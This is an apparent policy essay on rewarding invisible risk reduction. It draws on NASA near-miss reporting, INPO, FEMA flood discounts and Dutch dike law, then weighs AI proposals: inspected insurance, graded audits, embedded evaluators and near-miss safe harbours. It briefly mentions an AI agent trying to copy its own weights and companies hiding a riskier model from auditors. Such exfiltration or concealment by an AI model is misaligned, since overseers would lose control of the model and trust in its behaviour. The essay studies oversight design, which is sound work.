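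The small changes are better evidence of the alerts' influence than the famous rule is. When an airport replies to a particular alert by promising to repaint a marking, the reply shows why it acted. A national rule has many causes, and NASA listed its achievements for an anniversary, which gave it a reason to present its work favorably.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. This weakness became obvious on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) presented the warning signs to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. People had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. Price's group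 examined six systems, including NASA's.

In tracking data from January 2018 to February 2025, planes and helicopters came within 500 feet of each other an average of 5.6 times a month, about 480 times in all. On the helicopter route involved, 49% of helicopters flew above the altitude limit at least once.

The FAA held much of this information. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026) quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying "The data was in their own systems." The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators.

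Safety problems were also under-reported. The Army's safety system contained no reports of near misses around the airport. Some helicopter operators didn't know they had set off collision warnings in airliners. At the FAA, staff feared retaliation, and the Washington Examiner quotes Price as saying that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad." A confidential system lets a controller in that position send a warning elsewhere, but it can't make the FAA read it and move a helicopter route.

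In October 2026, the FAA tried to encourage companies to share more safety information. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order that generally exempts this information from public records requests if companies share it through a particular government-industry partnership. The exemption doesn't cover possible crimes or reckless conduct, and the FAA can still publish anonymous findings. Companies may well share more as a result. But a shortage of data was not the main problem near Washington, and more secrecy could make it harder for outsiders to notice the next time the FAA fails to act.

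The reporting system has also received little reward. Connell said in 2018 that its budget had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports kept breaking records. Only about 7% of reports reach the public database.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, in addition to the government's inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this unusual, because the companies oversee INPO but have also given it the authority to press them to change.

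Nuclear companies had a selfish reason to care how carefully their competitors worked, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. A nuclear company may lose its own licence after a rival's meltdown, unlike an airline, which may even gain some passengers when a rival has a crash.

INPO sends teams to inspect plants and collects data between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, says the data cover everything from single components to the number of events at a plant. Managers can compare their own reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry. If inspectors find a large enough gap, they write it up as an area for improvement.

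INPO also gives each plant a grade, which the chief executives of the other companies see but the public does not. An executive with a bad grade has to face peers who understand what it means and whose own businesses are at risk. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this involvement of top executives and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to fines or public embarrassment. Like the postal unions that monitored congressional committees, the executives are a small audience that can recognise good work when the public can't.

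Insurance adds to the pressure. Devanney, a blogger who is generally critical of INPO, says a company outside it could hardly get insured, which makes voluntary membership nearly compulsory. Insurers may also charge well-graded plants less, but outsiders can't measure any such discount without seeing the grades. It is therefore safer to say that insurance keeps companies in INPO than that it rewards the best of them.

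The usual evidence that INPO worked is that US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. A plant that runs 90% of the time produces 50% more electricity than it would at 60%. A well-maintained pump is less likely to fail in an emergency or to shut the plant down during normal operation. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to do much of the work INPO wanted.

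Reliability is an imperfect measure of safety, though. A plant can run without interruption for a year while its unused backup generator rusts. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO can't take all the credit for the improvement.

US nuclear plants have run for well over 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a similar accident (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the risk of such an accident were 1 in 500 per reactor-year, the chance of 4,000 reactor-years without one would be about 0.03%. If the risk were 1 in 4,000, the chance would be 37%. The record is therefore good evidence that the risk is now fairly low, but much weaker evidence that INPO lowered it, because it is hard to estimate the earlier risk from one accident.

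Secrecy is the most obvious objection to INPO. People who live near a plant can't find out its grade or tell whether INPO has gone easy on it. In 1990, two members of Congress asked for a review of the regulator's relationship with INPO, which GAO published as *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). A consultant in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says INPO's oversight goes "well beyond what the NRC does". If so, some of the most useful safety information is held privately. The government still carries out its own inspections, so the public doesn't have to rely on INPO alone.

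Devanney complains of almost the opposite, that INPO is a monopoly obsessed with paperwork and has no reason to weigh safety against cost. He says a plant pays about as much in INPO dues as it does for liability insurance. Both complaints could be right. An organisation that expects blame for a meltdown but not for expensive electricity will tend to demand too much of plants, as a drug regulator does of drug companies when nobody counts the patients who die waiting for approval.

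INPO also depends on everyone joining. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that several nuclear startups are resisting membership. A startup that stays out still benefits from the other plants' good reputation, which it could ruin with a single accident.

### Flood prevention on the insurance bill

Ordinary home insurance in the US doesn't cover floods, so FEMA, the federal disaster agency, runs a national flood insurance programme. FEMA's *Community Rating System* (2024) explains that people can buy this insurance only if their town enforces minimum rules on building in areas that flood. Since 1990, the Community Rating System has made the insurance cheaper for residents of towns that do more than the minimum.

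Towns earn points for 19 kinds of activity, including preserving open land, buying out at-risk houses, running flood warnings and informing residents. Every 500 points moves a town up one class. Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) note that the discounts range from 5% to 45%, and that each class adds five percentage points in high-risk areas.

The following example applies the real classes and discounts to an invented town. The town has 1,000 households in a high-risk area, and each would pay $1,000 a year without a discount.

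| What the town does | Total points | Class | Discount | Yearly bill per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves its maps and informs residents | 700 | 9 | 5% | $950 |
| Adds flood warnings and clears its drains | 1,450 | 8 | 10% | $900 |
| Keeps riverside land free of buildings | 2,100 | 6 | 20% | **$800** |

By the last row, residents together save $200,000 a year, and the mayor can point to the saving even if the river never floods. The discount gives residents a financial benefit from prevention, much like the direct relief payments that won votes for presidents, but that doesn't prove they will thank the mayor.

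The table also shows how a town can game the system. For a town with 1,450 points, another 50 would take a further $50 off every bill, even if they came from printing leaflets. Once it reached 1,500, the next 499 points would save residents nothing. An official who cares more about the discount than about floods therefore has reason to look for the cheapest points that reach the next threshold. FEMA's main defence against this is to give the most points for actions that permanently reduce risk, such as moving buildings out of danger, as First Street's *Take action to reduce flood risk with the Community Rating System (CRS)* explains.

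Somebody also has to check that towns do what they say. The Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System* describes a cycle in which a town recertifies its activities each year, and ISO, a company that works for insurers, visits in the fifth year. The visit can confirm that the town still runs its programmes, but not that those programmes would keep floodwater out of homes.

Estimates of the effect on losses vary widely. InsuranceNewsNet's *Studies from Texas A&M University Update Current Data on Disaster Risk Reduction* summarises a comparison in which participating communities had 41.6% lower flood claims, on average, than similar communities that didn't take part. Gourevitch and Pinter cite a study of Mississippi and Alabama that found about 6% less damage in Class 5 communities and no effect in Classes 6 to 9. If that study is right, the invented town's residents got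 a discount of up to 20% for work that prevented no measurable damage.

The two studies cover different places, but it is unlikely that both hold for the whole country. Suppose Classes 6 to 9 prevent no damage, and towns of Class 5 or better would otherwise suffer half of all participants' damage. Those towns would then have to prevent 83% of their damage to produce an average reduction of 41.6%. The larger estimate may partly reflect which towns volunteer. A town with a conscientious engineer is more likely to join, and it would probably have maintained its drains anyway.

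Participation is limited too. CEPR, a research organisation, counts a little over 1,700 communities with a rating, fewer than one in ten of those in the flood insurance programme. FEMA recovers the cost of their discounts by charging other customers more. This gives a town that has done nothing a small extra reason to join, if people there notice the higher charge.

### Dutch dikes and the law

In 1953, a storm broke through sea defences in the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a committee on how to prevent another such flood. David van Dantzig, a mathematician working for the committee, concluded that a dike should be raised until the next metre would cost more than the damage it would prevent.

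Suppose that each extra metre cuts the yearly chance of a flood to a tenth of what it was. In simplified form, the best level of risk is then

best yearly chance of a flood = (cost of one more metre × interest rate) / (2.3 × damage from a flood)

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. If another metre costs €100 million, the interest rate is 4% and a flood would do €10 billion of damage, the answer is about 1 in 5,800 a year. If a flood would do only €1 billion of damage, it is about 1 in 580. A district with ten times as much to lose should be ten times less likely to flood.

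The current standards, which became law in 2017, add a minimum level of protection for everyone. According to *What are the consequences of the new policy*, from the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water, nobody living behind the dikes should face a chance of drowning above 1 in 100,000 a year. If a flood would kill one resident in a hundred, for example, the local defences should let a flood through no more than once in 1,000 years on average. The programme's *Delta Decision* explains that the standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people, cause very large losses or damage vital infrastructure.

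Earlier standards mostly specified a water level that each dike had to withstand. The new ones also account for the chance that a dike fails for another reason, such as water seeping underneath. Dutch Water Sector, a news site, says the Netherlands was the first country to base a national standard on the probability of flooding.

Writing a numerical safety standard into law makes each dike repair less political. Politicians argue about the acceptable risk when they set the standard, and afterwards an inadequate dike is a breach of the law, whether or not anyone remembers the last flood. Cost-benefit calculations can also restrain politicians who want to look tough. In 2008, a government committee recommended making all the standards at least ten times stricter. A cost-benefit analysis found that this wasn't worthwhile everywhere, and that the money would do the most good along the Rhine and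 the Meuse.

Regional water authorities look after most of the 3,400 kilometres of main defences. *Assessing safety*, published by HHNK, the water authority for the area north of Amsterdam, says the authorities must assess these defences every twelve years, report the results to the minister and reinforce any that fail. Ruimtelijke Adaptatie, a Dutch site on climate adaptation, explains that each standard also has an "alert value", which signals to the authorities that a dike is getting weaker while there is still time to strengthen it.

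The money comes from the water authorities' own taxes and a ring-fenced Delta Fund, for which the government set aside about €1 billion a year until 2028. A separate official, the Delta Commissioner, proposes measures each year and has a legal duty to monitor and report progress. A minister can still cut the budget, but it is the commissioner's job to point that out.

The reports can be unflattering. Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp (2016), in *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*, expected about half of the main defences to need reinforcement. In many countries, an official who announced that half the flood defences were inadequate would start a scandal. The announcement was easier to make in the Netherlands because the shortfall came from new, stricter standards rather than from dikes getting worse. The government also had a fund and a national ranking of projects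 ready. This made the announcement more like a work plan, under which it is easier to blame whoever fails to do the repairs than whoever found the problem.

Nobody can say how many floods the new standards have prevented. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* found that, for 73 stretches of dike, an updated version of van Dantzig's method gave results close to the economic calculations behind the 2017 standards. That supports the standards as a sensible target but doesn't show that the dikes meet them. Residents can't tell by looking whether a dike would fail once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000, so they have to trust the engineers' models.

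Another weakness is that the defences have until 2050 to meet the standards, by which time most of today's ministers will have retired. The Dutch also remembered the 1953 flood, and a country that has never had such a flood might not have agreed to pay.

### What made them work

Three of the four arrangements followed a disaster. The exception, the Community Rating System, grew out of an insurance programme that was already paying for flood damage every year. This suggests that a field can start rewarding prevention without a disaster of its own, but that it helps if someone is already paying for the losses.

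All four also give observers something to judge in years without a disaster, such as a pilot's near miss, a faulty pump or a weak dike. These signs have to be closely tied to the real danger. The Community Rating System has the least convincing results of the four, partly because a town can earn points for activities whose effect on flooding is doubtful. It also helps if observers have a reason to want the truth. NASA wanted data for research and nuclear executives feared for their own licences, whereas a contractor who checks a town's paperwork has less at stake.

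The arrangements differ most in what they keep secret, which sensibly depends on how much they rely on people to volunteer information. A pilot can stay silent about a mistake that nobody else saw, so NASA has to offer something in exchange for a report. Inspectors can check a dike without anyone volunteering information, and publishing its condition puts pressure on the government to repair it. Nuclear plants fall in between. Inspectors can examine the equipment without the staff's consent, but they learn more if an operator can admit to a bad habit in confidence.

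These systems also differ in what happens after someone finds a problem. NASA can only send an alert. INPO can embarrass a chief executive in front of his peers, and FEMA can withhold a discount. Dutch law requires the water authority to strengthen the dike and provides a fund to help pay for it. The controllers near Washington had no such law to rely on when they asked the FAA to deal with the helicopters.

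## How could unseen risk reduction in AI be rewarded?

Outsiders can't see whether an AI company guards its model weights well, and the company has good reasons to keep its security measures private. Under most proposals for rewarding such work, somebody the public might trust would therefore inspect it, and the company would receive money, permission or legal protection depending on what that person found.

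| Proposal | Hidden work it reveals | Who sees it | Reward | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance priced on inspected safeguards | Precautions that lower expected claims | The insurer's inspectors | A lower premium | Improve only what the insurer checks |
| Graded audits | Security, testing and decisions inside the company | Auditors, who publish a conclusion | Trust from customers, investors and governments | Pick a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
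| Embedded evaluators | Daily practice, including work on unreleased models | Outsiders with the access of employees | A favourable report or, under some proposals, permission to proceed | Redact the findings or withdraw access |
| Vigilant incentives | Effort by private regulators | The government | A payment the regulator gets to keep | Miss unsafe conduct and hope nobody notices |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Failures that did no harm | Independent analysts | Protection from penalties | Report only what is about to leak |

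### A pledge or a better lock

Suppose a developer has the staff for only one safety project this year. It can make a public pledge, which costs $1 million and brings $4 million of goodwill from customers and officials. Or it can strengthen the security of its model weights, which costs $12 million and brings no goodwill because nobody outside hears about it. (All these numbers are invented.)

The stronger security would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $100 million in lost business, so the security would save it $3 million a year on average. A theft would also do $900 million of harm to other people, which the developer's insurer would have to cover. The insurer can't see the safeguards, so it charges the same premium whatever the developer does.

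| $ million a year | Pledge | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −1 | −12 |
| Goodwill | +4 | 0 |
| Developer's own losses avoided | 0 | +3 |
| **Total without inspection** | **+3** | **−9** |
| Total if security earns a $12 million discount | +3 | +3 |
| Total if security earns a $20 million discount | +3 | +11 |

Without an inspection, the developer makes the pledge, although the security would cost $12 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm. If an inspector can confirm the safeguards, the developer chooses the security once the insurer offers secure developers a premium discount of more than $12 million. The insurer can afford this because its expected claims fall by $27 million (3% of $900 million).

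Whether an insurance discount changes the developer's decision depends on how much of the harm the law makes the developer, and so its insurer, pay for. If they are liable for only $300 million, the security saves the insurer $9 million, which is too little to fund a large enough discount. The liability has to be at least $400 million, or slightly more if the insurer also pays for the inspection. Neither company has much reason to care about harm beyond what it could have to pay, so a theft that did $40 billion of damage would matter little more to them than one that did just enough to bankrupt them both.

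Insurance without inspection can make security worse, because a flat premium removes the developer's financial reason to improve it. An uninsured developer that expected to pay the whole $900 million itself would gain another $27 million from the stronger security, and so would choose it.

A weak inspection can make faking security more profitable than improving it. Suppose the developer could instead spend $2 million on paperwork that fools the inspector half the time. With a discount of $12.5 million, real security is worth $3.5 million to the developer, while the paperwork is worth $4.25 million on average. The discount has to exceed $14 million before real security is the best choice. If the paperwork fooled the inspector more than about three times in four, the insurer couldn't afford a large enough discount.

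### Pricing a disaster with little history

Flood insurers can learn from decades of claims, but an insurer of frontier developers would have very few claims to learn from. If six developers each had a 2% yearly risk of having their model weights stolen, there would be about a 30% chance of no thefts in ten years. If the yearly risk were 5%, the chance would be about 5%. Ten years without a theft would therefore be fair evidence of good security, but by then the models, the thieves and the safeguards would all have changed.

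The absence of known thefts may also be misleading. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably many similar cases unknown to the public.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI harms from their policies, while others sell special cover for them. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary harms from AI products than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that sell to the state.

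An insurer could base its discount on expert judgement instead of past claims. But an insurer that asks for less evidence will win customers from stricter rivals, and it may not find out for years that its prices were too low.

### What an audit can find

An audit can support an insurance discount, a government contract or a customer's decision, but only if people know how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, though they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

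| Level | Time and rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
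| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

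Getting companies to accept auditors who can look anywhere is harder than finding the money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $5 million in revenue about every 80 minutes on average.

The level of an audit matters a great deal for weight security, because an auditor who tests a chatbot through its public interface learns almost nothing about who can copy the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public product well but leave its stored weights exposed, or show auditors its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally. We therefore learn little from a promise to hire an auditor, like the one in the White House Accord, unless we know the level of the audit. If every audit report stated the level, a company that had paid for a deep audit could get credit for its depth without revealing any secrets.

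AI also changes faster than a dike or an airliner. A company can switch off a safety filter in an afternoon, and last month's audit may then no longer describe the system accurately. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. This gives a company a continuing reason to maintain its safeguards, but it also requires automatic monitoring, since a company might not report that a finding has lapsed.

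Who pays the auditor also matters. An auditor whose client can replace it next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. With so few frontier developers, that limit is hard to meet. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each.

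Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't choose one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Payment by insurers looks attractive in the premium example, since the insurer loses money if the auditor is wrong. A levy seems safer for catastrophic risks, where the insurer might not have to pay for most of the harm.

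### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

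In November, Amodei made this one of five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk, but it must follow a defined process.
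3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One method is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would create a much larger reward than an insurance discount. Suppose a new model would bring in a tenth of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or about $9 million a day. A $12 million security upgrade that got the model approved two days sooner would pay for itself. The prospect of earning that revenue sooner would also give a company a strong reason to game the test.

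Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, began working in Anthropic's offices in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

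METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports as well as agreed with them. In May, METR (2026) said that part of one report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. In November, after seeing a private version of a later report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold at the time.

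The public can't check much of the reasoning, though. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether it applied to every redaction. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Redaction would be harder to abuse if a regulator could read the full text and an arbitrator could settle disputes about it.

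*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisors. The objection about authority is the strongest, and a law requiring access would largely meet it. Such a law would not prevent friendships between evaluators and company staff, so evaluators might need to rotate between companies. METR has already run a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so its methods can work at more than one company.

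Anthropic also made hidden work visible without an inspector by postponing training of its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. A delay is more convincing than a pledge because it is expensive and easy to see. It doesn't show what the engineers did with the time, but embedded evaluators could check that.

The company's other step, a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve future ones, is less demanding. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. We can't tell from one morning's trading whether investors were rewarding caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one careless company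 is enough to put the public at risk.

### Paying regulators before they find anything

Governments could also license private regulators and require every AI company to use one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how a government should pay these regulators. Under a "bounty", a regulator gets paid only when it catches unsafe conduct. Under "vigilant incentives", it gets paid by default but loses the payment if it misses unsafe conduct.

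Each regulator chooses whether to be careful or careless. Being careful costs 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless regulator spends nothing and catches nobody. The companies see which kind of regulator they face and then decide how to behave. With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators earn the following:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
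|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | **1.2** |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | **0.2** | 0 |

A regulator that is paid a bounty for catching companies that cut corners earns nothing if its careful work deters them all. It then stops trying, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because a regulator that has deterred everyone still has nobody to catch. Vigilant incentives instead pay the regulator for the deterrence.

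The model assumes that the government discovers every case a careless regulator misses, so the payment for vigilance only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 unit. In a simple extension of the model, the payment must exceed 2 units if the government discovers only half of these cases, and 10 units if it discovers a tenth. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies independently. A government that can monitor them well may have less need for private regulators, though it could check a sample of companies and leave the rest to them.

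Another weakness, shown in the first row of the table, is that a careless regulator earns more than a careful one if companies are safe whatever happens. Regulators may therefore grow complacent after a long safe period, and Bova and colleagues find that this can bring unsafe conduct back.

Their results also come from simulated markets of 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy successful rivals, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which may plan further ahead. The model can produce too much regulation when the danger is small and cutting corners makes companies much faster. Strict regulation is easier to justify when a disaster would harm many people outside the company, because the company has no reason of its own to consider that harm.

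### Near misses when there are few suspects

A company that has just stopped an AI agent from copying its own weights has information that every other developer should hear, but it also has a good reason to keep quiet. On the invented scale used for the British institute, a company that admits a failure loses 10 units of reputation, while one that hides a failure with a 5% chance of exposure loses only 2.5 on average.

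A confidential reporting scheme with a safe harbour would have to reduce the loss caused by reporting from 10 units to less than 2.5. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 10%, a reduction to less than 5 units would be enough, so the two proposals work better together than either does alone.

Confidentiality is harder to provide for AI than for aviation. Once an analyst removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of pilots could have written it, but a description of an unusual failure in a very large model might fit only one or two companies. The analysts could privately warn other developers at once and publish later, after combining similar cases. Competitors would probably still guess some of the companies' names, so the legal protection has to be worth having even for a company that is identified.

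The safe harbour would also need limits. It shouldn't cover a failure that journalists are about to reveal, so companies should have to report failures within days of discovering them. It also shouldn't excuse a company from telling an outside victim, which OpenAI was slow to do in Australia. Companies might send hundreds of trivial reports to look open, so nobody should rank companies by how many they send. Staff should also be able to report directly, because managers may not want to hear about a near miss.

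Brundage and colleagues propose a separate safe harbour for auditors and outside researchers, who may fear lawsuits or lose their accounts for testing a model. Without this protection, an auditor might avoid the most dangerous systems. The safe harbour would cover only those who follow good practice, and Brundage and colleagues warn against letting both the developer and the auditor escape liability for the same harm.

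### Rewards for officials

An official who makes AI companies protect their model weights better needs evidence of the benefit before the next election or budget. One possibility is to publish independent estimates of the risk before and after the measure. Suppose three teams put the yearly chance of a major theft at 2%, 4% and 8% before a new security rule, and at 1.5%, 3% and 6% after it. Their estimates differ by a factor of four, but the teams agree that the rule cut the risk by a quarter. The official can claim credit for that reduction even though nobody knows the true risk.

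Officials rewarded for lowering estimated risk could game the system by choosing friendly estimators or encouraging a frightening first estimate. Someone else should choose the estimators, who should also predict more frequent events, such as the number of times inspectors break in during tests. Comparing those predictions with the results would soon show which estimators deserve attention. A dated estimate also protects an official who acts against a disaster that never comes, because voters can see how the risk looked at the time.

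A law could also set a date for reviewing each measure. Without a set date, an official who scraps a useless rule can be blamed for whatever happens next, but is unlikely to be blamed for keeping it. A scheduled review makes scrapping such rules routine. The reviewers should not work for the agency that wrote the rule, and they should look at costs, near misses and substitution as well as compliance.

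A protected budget, like the Dutch fund for flood defences, stops a minister from moving money from inspections that get little publicity to something easier to announce. It can also protect wasteful spending, so the protection should last only until the next review.

Publicity would help too, since voters seem willing to support prevention when they hear about it. But they may support a symbolic measure just as readily, so it would be better if officials waited to make an announcement until an inspector had found, for example, that five of six developers had closed a serious security hole. The officials could still hold a press conference, and it would reveal very little to potential thieves.

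### Who would reward the inspectors?

An inspector who gets a company to close a security hole can't show the theft this prevented. Paying inspectors for each fault they find would repeat the mistake of the bounty, because they would earn least at the safest companies and have a reason to exaggerate faults at other companies.

A better test is to send a second team to repeat some of the work, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as one way to check auditors. The overlap between the teams' findings can be used to estimate the total number of faults, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first team also found. The first team therefore probably finds about 80% of all faults, which suggests there are about 15 in total. If the teams had only 3 faults in common, the first team would be finding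 about 30%, and there would be about 40.

This method rewards thoroughness without waiting for a disaster. It works only if the teams don't share their findings, and it overrates both if some faults are too well hidden for either to find. It also needs enough faults to count, so at a very secure company the second team might have to plant some.

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to organise these checks, modelled on the US board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It could inspect auditors' work and take away their accreditation. Each layer can check a small sample of the work below it, so the chain of inspectors doesn't have to be endless. But if the same companies fund every layer, the top layer will have the same conflict of interest.

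Charitable funding avoids that conflict but creates a different one. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it extensive free access to their models. METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. Donors can read its published reports, but they can't easily see the private comment that led a company to fix something. A nonprofit inspector may therefore also gain more from a widely discussed report than from an unpublicized fix.

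Other frontier developers could be a better audience. They can recognise good inspection, and a disaster at one company could bring strict rules or lost customers for all of them, much as one nuclear accident threatens every plant. They are also rivals, so they shouldn't see each other's technical secrets, but they could see how thoroughly an auditor had inspected each company and how many serious faults remained unrepaired after six months.
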